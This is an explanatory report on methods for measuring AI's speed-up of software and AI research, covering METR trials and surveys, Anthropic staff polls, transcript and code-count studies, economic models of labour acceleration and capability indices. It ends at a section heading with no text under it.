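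TFD checked METR's data for signs of larger gains. On tasks where the developers expected AI to save a lot of time, the speed-up was 12%. For the developer with the highest estimate, it was 25%, though the highest of several dozen noisy estimates is usually too high. Neither figure is close to a doubling. But the analysis covers only submitted tasks, so it can't measure the speed-up AI would have given on tasks that people kept out of the trial.

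Even if people submit everything, gains this uneven can make the result misleading. The equation from the first trial averages the logarithms of the times, which gives the same answer as adding up the hours only if AI changes the time for every task by about the same proportion. Applied to all 100 tasks in the example, it would give a saving of about 50% instead of 27%, because the tenfold gains on 30 tasks have a larger effect on an average of logarithms. A trial would have to report the total hours as well.

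Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers give up mainly on the hard tasks, the tasks they finish will make working without AI look faster than it is. Some developers also produced better code or more documentation under one condition than the other, so the same task didn't always lead to the same result.

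Agents also made it harder to measure time. If an agent works for an hour while the developer spends ten minutes instructing it and fifty minutes on something else, the task might be recorded as taking one hour or ten minutes. Recording one hour leaves out most of the gain, while the ten-minute figure counts only the developer's effort, which is the right measure if the other fifty minutes were productive.

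METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless says the new data suggest "material acceleration" from recent models. The estimates alone are too weak to establish that. The conclusion depends mostly on what the developers told METR and on the direction of the bias. Developers kept out the work where they expected AI to help most, which would make the estimated speedup too low. AI was probably speeding them up by late 2025, but the trial gives little idea of how much.

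### Other ways to run a trial

METR has considered several changes, including running short, intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay. A developer who wouldn't give up AI for half of several months' work might give it up for half of one well-paid week, and might agree to include every task that came up. A short trial would also finish before the tools had changed much. But it would leave out projects that take longer than a week, and higher pay would make each task more expensive, when a precise estimate requires hundreds of tasks. Developers might also save up particular tasks for the week, so the researchers would have to check what the developers normally worked on.

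A trial could instead give everyone the same fixed tasks, as Peng and colleagues did. Nobody could hold back the tasks where AI helps most, and researchers could grade all the results by the same standard. But the trial would be less realistic. In METR's first trial, the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects seemed to be one reason why AI slowed them down, and a fixed task would usually remove that advantage. The choice of tasks could also determine the result. In the example of the 100 tasks, researchers would find a speed-up of 10 if they used only the 30, and none if they used only the 70.

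The third possibility is to randomise people instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would no longer have a reason to hold back particular tasks. The trial could also capture changes in what they work on, which METR's trials couldn't do properly. The researcher with the dashboards would build them only if she were in the AI group, and the trial could compare the value of everything each group produced. It could also handle agents running in parallel, because it would compare whole weeks instead of single tasks. Someone would still have to judge the value of the work, since the hours spent on it don't measure that.

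METR points out that fewer of the most enthusiastic AI users would join a trial that randomises people, since they might have to do without AI throughout. Randomising people also gives less precise results, because people differ in how fast they work. Most of those differences cancel out when each developer does some tasks with AI and some without, but they can swamp the effect of AI when each developer works only one way. Suppose about two thirds of developers work at between 0.6 and 1.65 times the typical speed. Detecting a task speed-up of 1.1 would then take roughly 860 people, even if each did so many tasks that variation in task difficulty no longer mattered. Measuring everyone's speed before the trial would reduce that number.

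Trials outside software have randomised people. In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on biology tasks. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use AI models from mid-2025. The AI group had no statistically significant advantage in completing the full set of core tasks, the most demanding measure, although the results leaned in its favour. Keeping half the participants from using AI was probably easier than in software trials, because these participants weren't giving up a tool they relied on for their jobs.

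### No published trial of frontier AI researchers

By mid-November 2026, no company that builds the most capable models appeared to have published a randomised trial of its own AI researchers. METR's trials used open-source developers, and its *Notes*, a list of its less formal research, includes no new trial of developers since February.

METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining AI's effect on research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the evidence included data on model performance, training compute and staffing, as well as staff surveys and interviews with about 15 employees. Lorica doesn't list a randomised trial. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the company could have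 run a trial that outsiders don't know about. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish responded to the assessment in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that AI was speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much".

A trial on short coding tasks would take such a company very little extra work. If AI makes its researchers 1.5 times as fast, about 75 two-hour tasks should be enough to detect the speedup, provided the tasks vary about as much as those in METR's first trial. The researchers would have to do half of the tasks without AI, which would take about 25 extra hours. The company could require its staff to include every task of a given kind, which METR can't do with volunteers.

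Whole research projects would be far more expensive to study. If each project takes one person four weeks, 75 projects take 300 weeks of work, or about six years. The projects would also use compute for experiments. A project that finishes early may have answered its question badly. Some researchers, and perhaps their managers, would object to a month of work without AI.

So a trial could measure how much AI speeds up a company's coding with fairly few resources, but coding speedup is only one part of the labour acceleration that the company's safety policy may depend on. METR has also turned to other methods, including a 2026 survey of 349 technical workers about their own productivity.

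## What researchers say about their own speed-up

A survey is the quickest way to estimate uplift. A company can question a hundred researchers in a week without taking AI away from them. But each researcher has to recall what they did over some period, imagine doing it without AI, and estimate the difference. People who have worked with AI every day for a year may barely remember how long things used to take. Even the developers in METR's first trial, who did nearly half of their tasks without AI, thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

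The wording of the question matters too. The researcher with the dashboards could honestly answer 20, 5.75 or 1.25, depending on whether the question is about a single dashboard, this week's tasks or the value of her week. If she is asked only about "productivity", she has to choose which of these to report.

### Anthropic's numbers

Anthropic's staff have reported larger and larger gains since 2025. The table gives their answers as multiples of what they thought they would have achieved without AI, so a gain of 50% appears as 1.5.

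| Date and model | Who answered | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 132 engineers and researchers | Average 1.5 |
| November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 | Fewer than 20 heavy users | Median 2, mean above 3 |
| February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 staff | Median 2, mean 2.5, range 1.3 to 8 |
| April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview | 130 people in a Slack poll | About 4 |
| Mid-2026, Claude Mythos 5 | Staff using the model | About 6 |
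| October 2026, best internal model | Staff using the model, in informal Slack polls | About 12 |

For the first survey, Anthropic (2025) posted a questionnaire in company Slack channels, which drew 68 responses, and messaged 207 people on 20 teams, 64 of whom replied. The questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, begins by asking for the respondent's name. Anthropic acknowledges that respondents may have described Claude too favorably because they weren't anonymous, and that people with strong views about Claude may have been more likely to reply.

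The main question was how Claude affected the respondent's productivity, with answers in bands such as "I get 40-60% more done in the same time". The top band, which 14% of people chose, covered any gain above 100%. Calculating an average requires choosing a number for that band. If Anthropic used 100%, but those people had really gained 300%, the average gain would be 78% instead of 50%.

The reported increase in output also includes work that nobody would have bothered with before. Staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that 27% of this work wouldn't have happened otherwise, or about 16% of everything they did. If these shares refer to output, then of every 1.5 units of work people now finish, compared with 1 before, about 0.24 are extra and 1.26 are work they would have done anyway. Taken at face value, their answers imply a gain in value of between 26% and 50%, provided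 the extra work, such as dashboards and tidied-up code, is worth no more than the usual work.

Anthropic reported much smaller surveys in its system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The mean reported speed-up fell from above 3x for Opus 4.5 to 2.52x for Opus 4.6, while the median stayed at 2x. The newer model is unlikely to have helped less. Only 16 people answered the Opus 4.6 survey, so one person could shift the mean a lot. If a single respondent gave the highest answer, 8x, leaving that person out would cut the mean to about 2.15x.

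In the same month as the Opus 4.6 survey, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that coding models gave a "total factor" speed-up of perhaps 15% to 20%, much less than the staff reported. He probably meant the progress of the company as a whole, so his figure doesn't directly contradict theirs. But in Greenblatt's model, overall progress that is 15% to 20% faster implies a labour acceleration of about 1.45 to 1.6, which is still well below the staff's median of 2.

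The fourfold figure for Mythos Preview came from a Slack poll. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that it took the result seriously and that the result fitted its own experience with the model. Greenblatt complained that the public knew almost nothing about the poll, including what the question was and how long people had spent on it. Anthropic gave more details in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7. In June, Anthropic conceded in *When AI builds itself* that even fourfold was probably too high, because people tend to overrate AI's help.

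By October the staff's estimates had tripled. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes the same polls as showing people working up to 12 times as fast. The first article gives an average gain in productivity and the second a maximum gain in speed, so their readers would come away with different ideas of what the staff had claimed. METR, which reported the polls in its November assessment of Anthropic, considered them very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because a gain for individuals isn't the same as a speed-up of the whole company.

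### Why the numbers are not a trend

Reported uplift grows eightfold over the 14 months between the first and last rows of the table, but very little of that growth can be trusted. The respondents changed from a broad group of engineers and researchers to a handful of heavy users, and then to people who answered a Slack poll. Some of the figures are means and others are medians, and a few large answers can raise a mean far above the median. The 2025 questionnaire put every gain above a doubling in the same band, so it couldn't have recorded a twelvefold gain.

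Researchers' work has probably also changed, with more of each week going to "Cadillac tasks" that inflate any answer about speed. The timing of a poll may matter too, because someone who has just got a new model is likely to think of the tasks it has sped up and may not yet have noticed how much of the week the other tasks now take.

In METR's first trial, developers overstated their speed with AI by about 50%, but there is no reason to expect the same error from different people with better tools and a different question. Correcting for that error would reduce the fourfold gain for Mythos Preview to 2.7. The trial is the only study METR knows of that compared a survey with an experiment for the same people and the same measure. Across separate studies, surveys tend to show larger gains than experiments. But most of the relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys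 in 2025 or later, so better AI could explain part of the difference.

The staff's answers could also be checked against the company's actual progress, though this is a weak test. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's surveys and interviews are consistent with AI doubling the pace of the company's progress. In Greenblatt's model, a labour acceleration of 12 would make overall progress about 2.9 times as fast with his preferred exponent, 1.7 times with the lowest he finds plausible and 4.1 times with the highest. A doubling is consistent with any labour acceleration from about 3.7 to 21, depending on which exponent in that range is used, so it wouldn't rule out any of the staff's answers of 4, 6 and 12.

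### METR's survey

METR tried to solve the wording problem in a survey it ran from February to April 2026. The 349 respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. METR asked one question about speed and three about value, which it defined as whatever the respondent, their team or their leadership would find valuable.

One value question was how many months the respondent would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. The researcher with the dashboards should answer 1.25. Another was what fraction of that value would have remained without AI, and she should answer 80%. The third was how many copies of the respondent, with the same skills and knowledge but no AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. She should answer somewhat more than 1.25, because several people can't divide up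 a job perfectly.

| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Speed, around March 2026 | 3x |
| Value, around March 2026, three wordings | 1.4x to 2x |
| Value in March 2025, from memory | 1.3x |
| Value in March 2027, forecast | 2.5x |

As METR expected, people reported a larger gain in speed than in value. But they didn't seem to distinguish clearly between the value questions. Someone who says that last month's work would have taken two months without AI should also say that half its value would have remained, but METR found a meaningful gap between the answers to the two questions. The number of copies also wasn't clearly higher than the number of months. Many respondents may have had a general impression of how much AI helps them and fitted it to each question.

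The estimates for different years are easier to compare than Anthropic's because the same people answered the same question about each year, though they had to remember how useful AI had been a year earlier. Their figure of 1.3x for March 2025 is close to what the developers in METR's first trial believed at the time, when AI was slowing them down. This agreement is evidence that people's impressions are fairly stable, but it is very weak evidence about whether AI helped in early 2025.

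METR recruited people through GitHub, university and conference directories, X and its staff's professional networks. About 2% of those it emailed took part, even though most participants received payment, averaging $200, so the people who answered may have been unusually interested in the subject. Those who used AI more or had more experience with it reported larger gains, which could mean that practice helps or that people who believe in AI use it more.

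METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew about the trial in which people had overestimated AI's help, so they may have lowered their answers and been more accurate. They may also have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their work. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If that explanation is right, the survey's medians are too high, and telling people about the usual error might make their answers more accurate.

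The evidence against the most extreme answers is firmer. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions, and METR examined public work by two of them. It was confident that both had overstated the gain, because their published work didn't look enormously more valuable. Two others described AI abilities that METR found hard to believe. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected that the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value. It didn't have enough information to judge the last two. Seven cases are too few to estimate how much everyone else exaggerates, but an average that includes answers like these shouldn't be taken literally.

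### Could a model replace a junior researcher?

Companies also ask staff whether a model could do a colleague's job, and use the answers as evidence about its autonomy. By the time of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's models scored so high on most of its tests of autonomous work that the tests were no longer very informative. In its February 2026 Risk Report, the company therefore relied mainly on its survey of 16 staff to argue that the model wasn't close to automating AI research. The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an L4, an entry-level researcher, within three months and with modest improvements to the tools around it.

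Anthropic wrote that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. Anthropic showed METR the questions, and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* first criticises the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so a researcher who thought the chance was 1% would have had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was 45%. Even if all 16 had chosen it, Anthropic couldn't have concluded that the chance was very low.

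At first, five of the 16 chose something higher. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. That may be true, but people might feel pressured to give a more reassuring answer in conversation than on a form. Anthropic also wouldn't have found out if some of the other 11 had misunderstood the question in the opposite direction, so the follow-ups could only make the model look less capable. One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person as a no.

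The survey's presentation may have had a similar effect. Staff could see from its title and opening lines that the company would use it to decide on ASL-4, a stricter level in Anthropic's safety policy. The crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. People who overrate AI would tend to make the results too alarming, while a hint about the expected answer would make them too reassuring. Nobody knows which effect was larger. METR also doubted that staff who had spent little time with a model could judge what it might do with better tools.

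METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It still agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a risky field of research. It also found that the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up progress enormously without fully replacing any researcher.

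Anthropic gave METR a summary of the follow-ups, which contained no sign of strong pressure on the five. According to the summary, the person who gave no direct answer "was clearly answering something different". METR still objected to the count and expected Anthropic to correct it. METR published two versions of its review, one of the original Risk Report and one that assumed the correction.

METR had far more private data when it reviewed Anthropic's next Risk Report, from August 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

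### The case for asking anyway

Both METR and Greenblatt want AI companies to run more surveys, provided they run better ones. Surveys take little effort to run, and a company can repeat them with every new model. They can also cover models that outsiders can't use. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview without releasing it to the public, the Slack poll was, in Greenblatt's view, about the only direct public evidence of how much the model sped up research, and any other estimate required extrapolating from older models.

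Staff also know things that no test can measure, such as whether a dashboard changed anyone's mind about an experiment, or whether a team is waiting for code or for chips. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, staff reported the smallest gains in design and planning, and in interviews they said they usually kept that work for themselves. Some said certain tasks took longer with Claude because they had to fix its code. Such details can help explain why a large gain in coding produces a smaller gain in research, even if the respondents' estimates of the total gain are unreliable.

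Greenblatt first asks companies to publish the exact survey question, say how long people spent answering it, and admit if the poll was low-effort. He also wants them to say if the answers mostly reflect people's general feeling about a model, so that a different wording would have made little difference. Finally, he asks for the company's own view. Anthropic could, for example, publish co-founder Jared Kaplan's estimate of the serial labour acceleration it is getting, along with his reasons.

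He would also rather survey people who understand the different meanings of uplift and have thought carefully about AI forecasting than an unbiased sample of staff. He guesses that well-informed Anthropic employees would have put the serial acceleration from Mythos Preview closer to 1.5 than to 4. METR similarly suggests asking managers or people who study productivity, since they are more used to judging what a team's work is worth. Either approach would reduce the confusion over wording. But a small group of experts who talk to one another may share the same mistakes, and managers may be further from the daily work, so a company would do well to publish these groups' answers next to those of ordinary staff.

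Ideally, Greenblatt says, an outside body would survey or interview people at several companies in the same way. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic did some of this but covered only one company. Greenblatt thinks good measurements could settle real disagreements. If he became convinced the fourfold gain was a true serial acceleration, his median forecast for fully automated coding would move from four years away to about 1.3 years away.

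For surveys about replacing a researcher with AI, METR recommends that companies let people give any percentage, or at least offer an answer such as "<1% chance". It also recommends using neutral wording, asking more than 16 people, and reporting how long each had used the model.

METR also wants to check people's answers against their behavior. The median respondent in its survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers receive most of the benefit of faster work and some people named more than their whole salary. In a future survey, it would like to offer people real money to give up AI for a month, and take it away from some of those who accept. It also hopes to resurvey the same people over time, and could then compare their answers in March 2027 with the 2.5x they predicted. A match would be encouraging,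 although it might only mean that people are good at predicting their own impressions.

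## Code counts, transcripts and other work records

Ordinary work leaves records that don't depend on anyone's memory. A company's version control system records every code change and its author. Agent transcripts show what people asked for and what the agents did, and tool logs show how many hours people used an agent and what it cost. A company can examine these records for all its staff, not only those who answer a poll, and can go back to the months before agents arrived. METR plans to use such data more now that trials are harder to run.

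But the records cover only what happened. If the researcher with the dashboards builds ten in a week, her company will have the code for all ten and transcripts showing how quickly she built them. Those files don't show that she would never have built them by hand, or that each is worth only two hours of her usual work.

### The share of code that AI writes

The most widely quoted record is the share of code that AI wrote. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged (accepted) into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

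Even a simple measure like the share of code written by AI can be disputed. In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later, articles credited him with saying that this had come true at Anthropic, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argued that it hadn't. Its author also guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI lets people easily generate a lot of very low-value code.

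AI can write a large share of code while raising output only slightly. For *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions in the work of 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of the functions in the United States but raised developers' output of code by only 3.6%. Most of the AI-written functions had apparently replaced code that people would have written anyway. The data run to the end of 2024, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, so they mostly predate agents.

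### METR's transcript study

Transcripts are more informative than line counts because they show what a person wanted and often whether they accepted the result. For its February 2026 transcript study, METR collected 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff using Claude Code in January. For each person and day, it calculated a time savings factor, the task speed-up on everything the person did with Claude Code that day.

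To measure the time with AI, METR divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted those in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted only once, even if the person was directing several agents. Someone who typed in 12 windows was counted as working for two hours. This method leaves out any window in which the person read the agent's code without typing, so it makes the time savings look larger.

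GPT-4o first shortened the transcripts by summarising the agent's actions, while keeping the code changes. GPT-5 then judged which requests had succeeded and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the same results without AI. GPT-5 was instructed to leave out failed and abandoned work, time spent setting up agents, and fixes for trivial bugs that the agent had introduced. If GPT-5 estimated that the results of those two hours would have taken eight hours without AI, the factor was 4.

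The factors for the seven people ranged from 2.1 to 11.6, or from about 1.5 to 13 once METR allowed for day-to-day variation. The person with the highest factor ran more than two agents at a time on average and sometimes left them working alone for hours. In his most extreme session, he typed two messages and the agent compared 23 software tools. GPT-5 estimated that this work would have taken 785 minutes without AI, 196 times as long as he had spent on it. METR's trials could have missed gains of this kind because they had developers do one task at a time.

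But his average factor of 11.6 is hard to take literally. He used Claude Code for about 11 hours on a typical active day, which at that rate would equal about 130 hours of an experienced engineer's work.

METR compared GPT-5's estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI with 34 estimates made by its staff. GPT-5's were usually within a factor of two or three of the staff's, and the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.83. That is high, but the staff were also guessing, and nobody had timed the same tasks done without AI.

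### Why the savings are a soft upper bound

METR believes the true gain in productivity was much smaller than these factors. One reason is that some of the work was "Cadillac tasks", which people wouldn't have done without AI. A staff member looked at eight of their own pull requests and judged that 3.5 of them were tasks of this kind. Those made up about 47% of the estimated time that all eight would have taken without AI. If that extra work was worth nothing, a factor of 4 would shrink to about 2.1.

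GPT-5 also tended to overestimate, giving a longer time than the person did in most of the 34 cases. It treated a session as successful when the user quit without complaining, and it missed cases where a new session was a second attempt at a task that had already failed. It also estimated times for a general software engineer, but METR's staff mostly do work they specialise in and would have been quicker. When METR asked several of them how much faster Claude Code had made their day's tasks, all of their answers were below the calculated factor. People usually overestimate how much AI helps them, which suggests that the calculated factor is too high.

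Finally, the transcripts cover only part of the day. If a researcher spends four hours coding with a factor of 4 and four hours in meetings that AI doesn't speed up, the same eight-hour day would have taken 20 hours without AI, a factor of 2.5. The upper bound is "soft" because someone who gained even more from AI outside Claude Code could exceed it, although METR doubts that any of the seven did.

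### Anthropic's estimate from conversations

METR took its definition of time savings from Anthropic, which had applied it to 100,000 conversations on its chatbot website, Claude.ai. The tasks came from many occupations, including teaching and law. Claude estimated how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took the user with AI. By its estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and the time saved was about 80%, a fivefold speed-up.

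Anthropic's sample is far larger than METR's, but a chat records less of the work. If a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes of chat and the person then spends 30 minutes checking and correcting the answer, the saving is 47% rather than 80%. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and notes that randomised trials have generally found smaller savings.

It tested Claude's estimates against tracked working times, which METR didn't do. For 1,000 software tasks, Claude's estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the actual times on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.67 for the developers' own estimates. Claude saw only each task's title and description. It overestimated how long short tasks took and underestimated long ones, so its estimates are better for comparing large groups of tasks than for working out how much time one team saved.

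### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company called the increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", The Decoder reported. In July, Kwa tried to work out how much labour acceleration the increase implied.

He began with a Cobb-Douglas function for a researcher's two kinds of work:

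research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and each quantity is a multiple of its old level. Kwa set β at one half, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. He also assumed that AI gave no help with other work, which therefore stayed at 1:

research output = 8^0.5 × 1^0.5 ≈ 2.83

In this model, researchers who divide their time sensibly keep spending half of it on coding, however fast coding becomes. They do as much other work as before, so all the gain comes from the code. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times as fast, the result would be about 3.2.

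Kwa then tried a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. The elasticity, σ (sigma), measures how easily code can replace other work. When σ is 1, the function is Cobb-Douglas, and at lower values the two kinds of work depend on each other more.

| σ | Coding speed-up needed for 8x code | Share of time now spent coding | Labour acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
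| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The last column barely changes because two effects offset each other. If coding and other work depend on each other, researchers respond to faster coding by moving time to other work. To produce eight times the code in less time, they must be coding extremely fast, and they gain a lot from the hours this frees. If code easily replaces other work, they spend more time coding, so a smaller coding speed-up explains the increase. The effects cancel almost exactly when code output has risen about 7.4 times. Kwa considers values of σ below 0.5 implausible because he doubts that researchers code more than 23 times as fast or spend less than 17% of their time coding.

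In Kwa's third model, AI speeds up low-stakes code, such as a quick chart, more than code where mistakes have serious consequences. If low-stakes code used to take half of all coding time, and AI now speeds that half up 23 times and the rest 2.8 times, the labour acceleration would be about 2.5. Kwa's plausible range for this model is 2.3 to 2.7, and his overall central estimate is also about 2.5.

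### How much of the new code counts

All three models count a new line of code as equivalent to an old line of the same kind. Kwa gives several reasons why a new line may be worth less, one of which is that AI may write more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code to a task when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4, and the third model then gives an acceleration of only about 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than a factor of two. Code per person rose from 2.5 times its old level in late 2025 to eight times in mid-2026, although AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period.

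Staff may also be writing code that is barely useful. At METR, people have redone a project's entire statistical method just for one sanity check. Kwa's models allow for extra code being less valuable, but not for people who keep coding with AI because they enjoy it. Kwa also notes that research would have sped up less if the extra code came mainly from staff who don't do research.

METR's Nate Rush agreed with Kwa that a twofold gain was plausible but thought Kwa had concluded too much from a single metric. Rush suggested that if AI code was 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it had very little value, the real increase in code would be closer to 2.5 times, and "then the argument falls apart".

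Their disagreement is easier to see with Kwa's first formula, applied to different increases in useful code and different values of β:

| Increase in useful code | Coding was a third of the work | Half | Two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8x (every line counts) | 2.0x | 2.8x | 4.0x |
| 4.4x (Kwa's correction for wordiness) | 1.6x | 2.1x | 2.7x |
| 2.5x (Rush's example) | 1.4x | 1.6x | 1.8x |

Rush's example with β at one half gives almost the same acceleration as Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's published count is compatible with every number in the table. Kwa's results hardly depend on σ, but they depend heavily on how much code is useful and how much of the job was coding. Only Anthropic has the data to determine either amount.

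### From pull requests to releases

Two studies of commercial and open-source software looked at what happened to the extra code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests per month as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

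Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months for colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate was that AI multiplied output by 1.46, which is consistent with the Redwood Research author's guess that a 90% share needn't mean a doubling. Two other methods put the average gain after adoption at only 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the usual level. The researchers think these two methods understate the gain because it grows with practice.

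Developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed roughly flat, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show the new features were worth having.

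Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked at a later stage, the release of finished software. They compared more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Adding up the effects of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone, they estimated these increases:

| What they counted | Multiple of the level without AI |
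|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects a developer worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Comparing a 180% rise in commits with a 30% rise in releases slightly overstates the gap. The first figure includes the effect of agents that work alone, but the second doesn't, because those agents can't publish a release themselves. Without them, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases. The number of new apps also rose in most of the four app marketplaces the researchers examined, but people's total use of new apps didn't rise in any of them.

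Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's limited capacity to review, combine and publish what AI produces. They estimate σ at 0.25, but for the stages of making software, not for how one researcher divides her time. In Kwa's CES model, a value that low would require Anthropic's researchers to code more than 114 times as fast as before. Kwa would conclude that σ must be higher at Anthropic, but someone who trusted the low estimate could equally conclude that Anthropic's staff are producing more code than their research can use.

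### Software companies and AI laboratories

Demirer and colleagues warn that their numbers may not apply outside software. For AI research, the numbers could be too high or too low. Research code often needs to run only once, and a researcher testing a new training method doesn't have to publish a release or attract app users, so some of the obstacles that held back software developers disappear. The company that He and colleagues studied gained 44% in repositories created since 2022, and a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Much experimental code is also new, and AI companies' staff can use the best models before anyone else.

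But AI researchers also have to wait for chips to run an experiment, then decide whether to believe the result. Extra code helps with neither unless it reduces the chip time experiments need or makes their results clearer. The finding that much of a gain in coding is lost at later stages therefore probably applies to AI research too, but the ratio between commits and releases does not.

### Measuring what the code was worth

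A company could begin by checking how long AI-written code lasts. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines of code in 215 open-source repositories until someone changed or deleted them. Lines from AI agents were about 17% less likely than human lines to be modified at any given moment when every pull request counted equally, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when every line counted equally.

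The choice matters because a few pull requests are huge. Suppose 99 pull requests add ten lines each that nobody touches, and one adds 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later. Then 91% of the lines have changed, but only 1% of the pull requests have. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), the same researchers ran 88 versions of the analysis. When they treated every line as independent, code by Devin, an agent that works largely alone, was modified sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories. When they allowed for lines in the same repository tending to change together, this was true in only three. A company should therefore choose its method before it looks at the results.

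How long research code survives is also a poor measure of its worth. A dashboard that nobody opens may stay untouched for years, while the code for a decisive experiment may be deleted the next day because it's no longer needed. Records of use would be more informative. A company could draw a random sample of code merged six months earlier and check how often anyone has run it since, whether other teams have built on it, and whether it produced a result that changed a decision. Researchers could also judge whether they would have bothered to write the code by hand, without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote it.

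Anthropic could measure wordiness by having an AI cut each code sample to the fewest lines that still do the same job. It would need to run the same checks on code from before 2025, since people also wrote plenty of useless code by hand. If a line of today's code is half as useful as a line from 2024, Anthropic's eightfold increase would become fourfold, and Kwa's first estimate would fall from 2.8 to 2. Anthropic could also publish how much time its researchers spend coding, which would narrow down both β and σ.

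## Measuring the pace of progress directly

Trials, surveys and work records all start from what individual people achieve. The company must then estimate how much faster its models improve as a result, and that estimate depends heavily on how much the research relies on chips. A company can skip this step by measuring its models' improvement directly. It tests each new model, plots the scores against time, checks whether the line has become steeper, and then looks for the cause. Staff don't have to guess how much they would have done without AI, and work that nobody uses, such as unneeded dashboards, doesn't inflate the result. The method also fits the three safety-policy conditions that concern the overall pace of progress, whatever its causes.

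No single benchmark can supply the scores for long, because new models soon get nearly everything right. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index therefore combines many benchmarks. It estimates a capability for every model and a difficulty for every benchmark at the same time, using an equation of this kind:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

Here s sets how sharply scores on a benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Researchers can use the equation to compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both. Anthropic keeps its own version, called the AECI, which also covers its unreleased models.

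### A line with a bend in it

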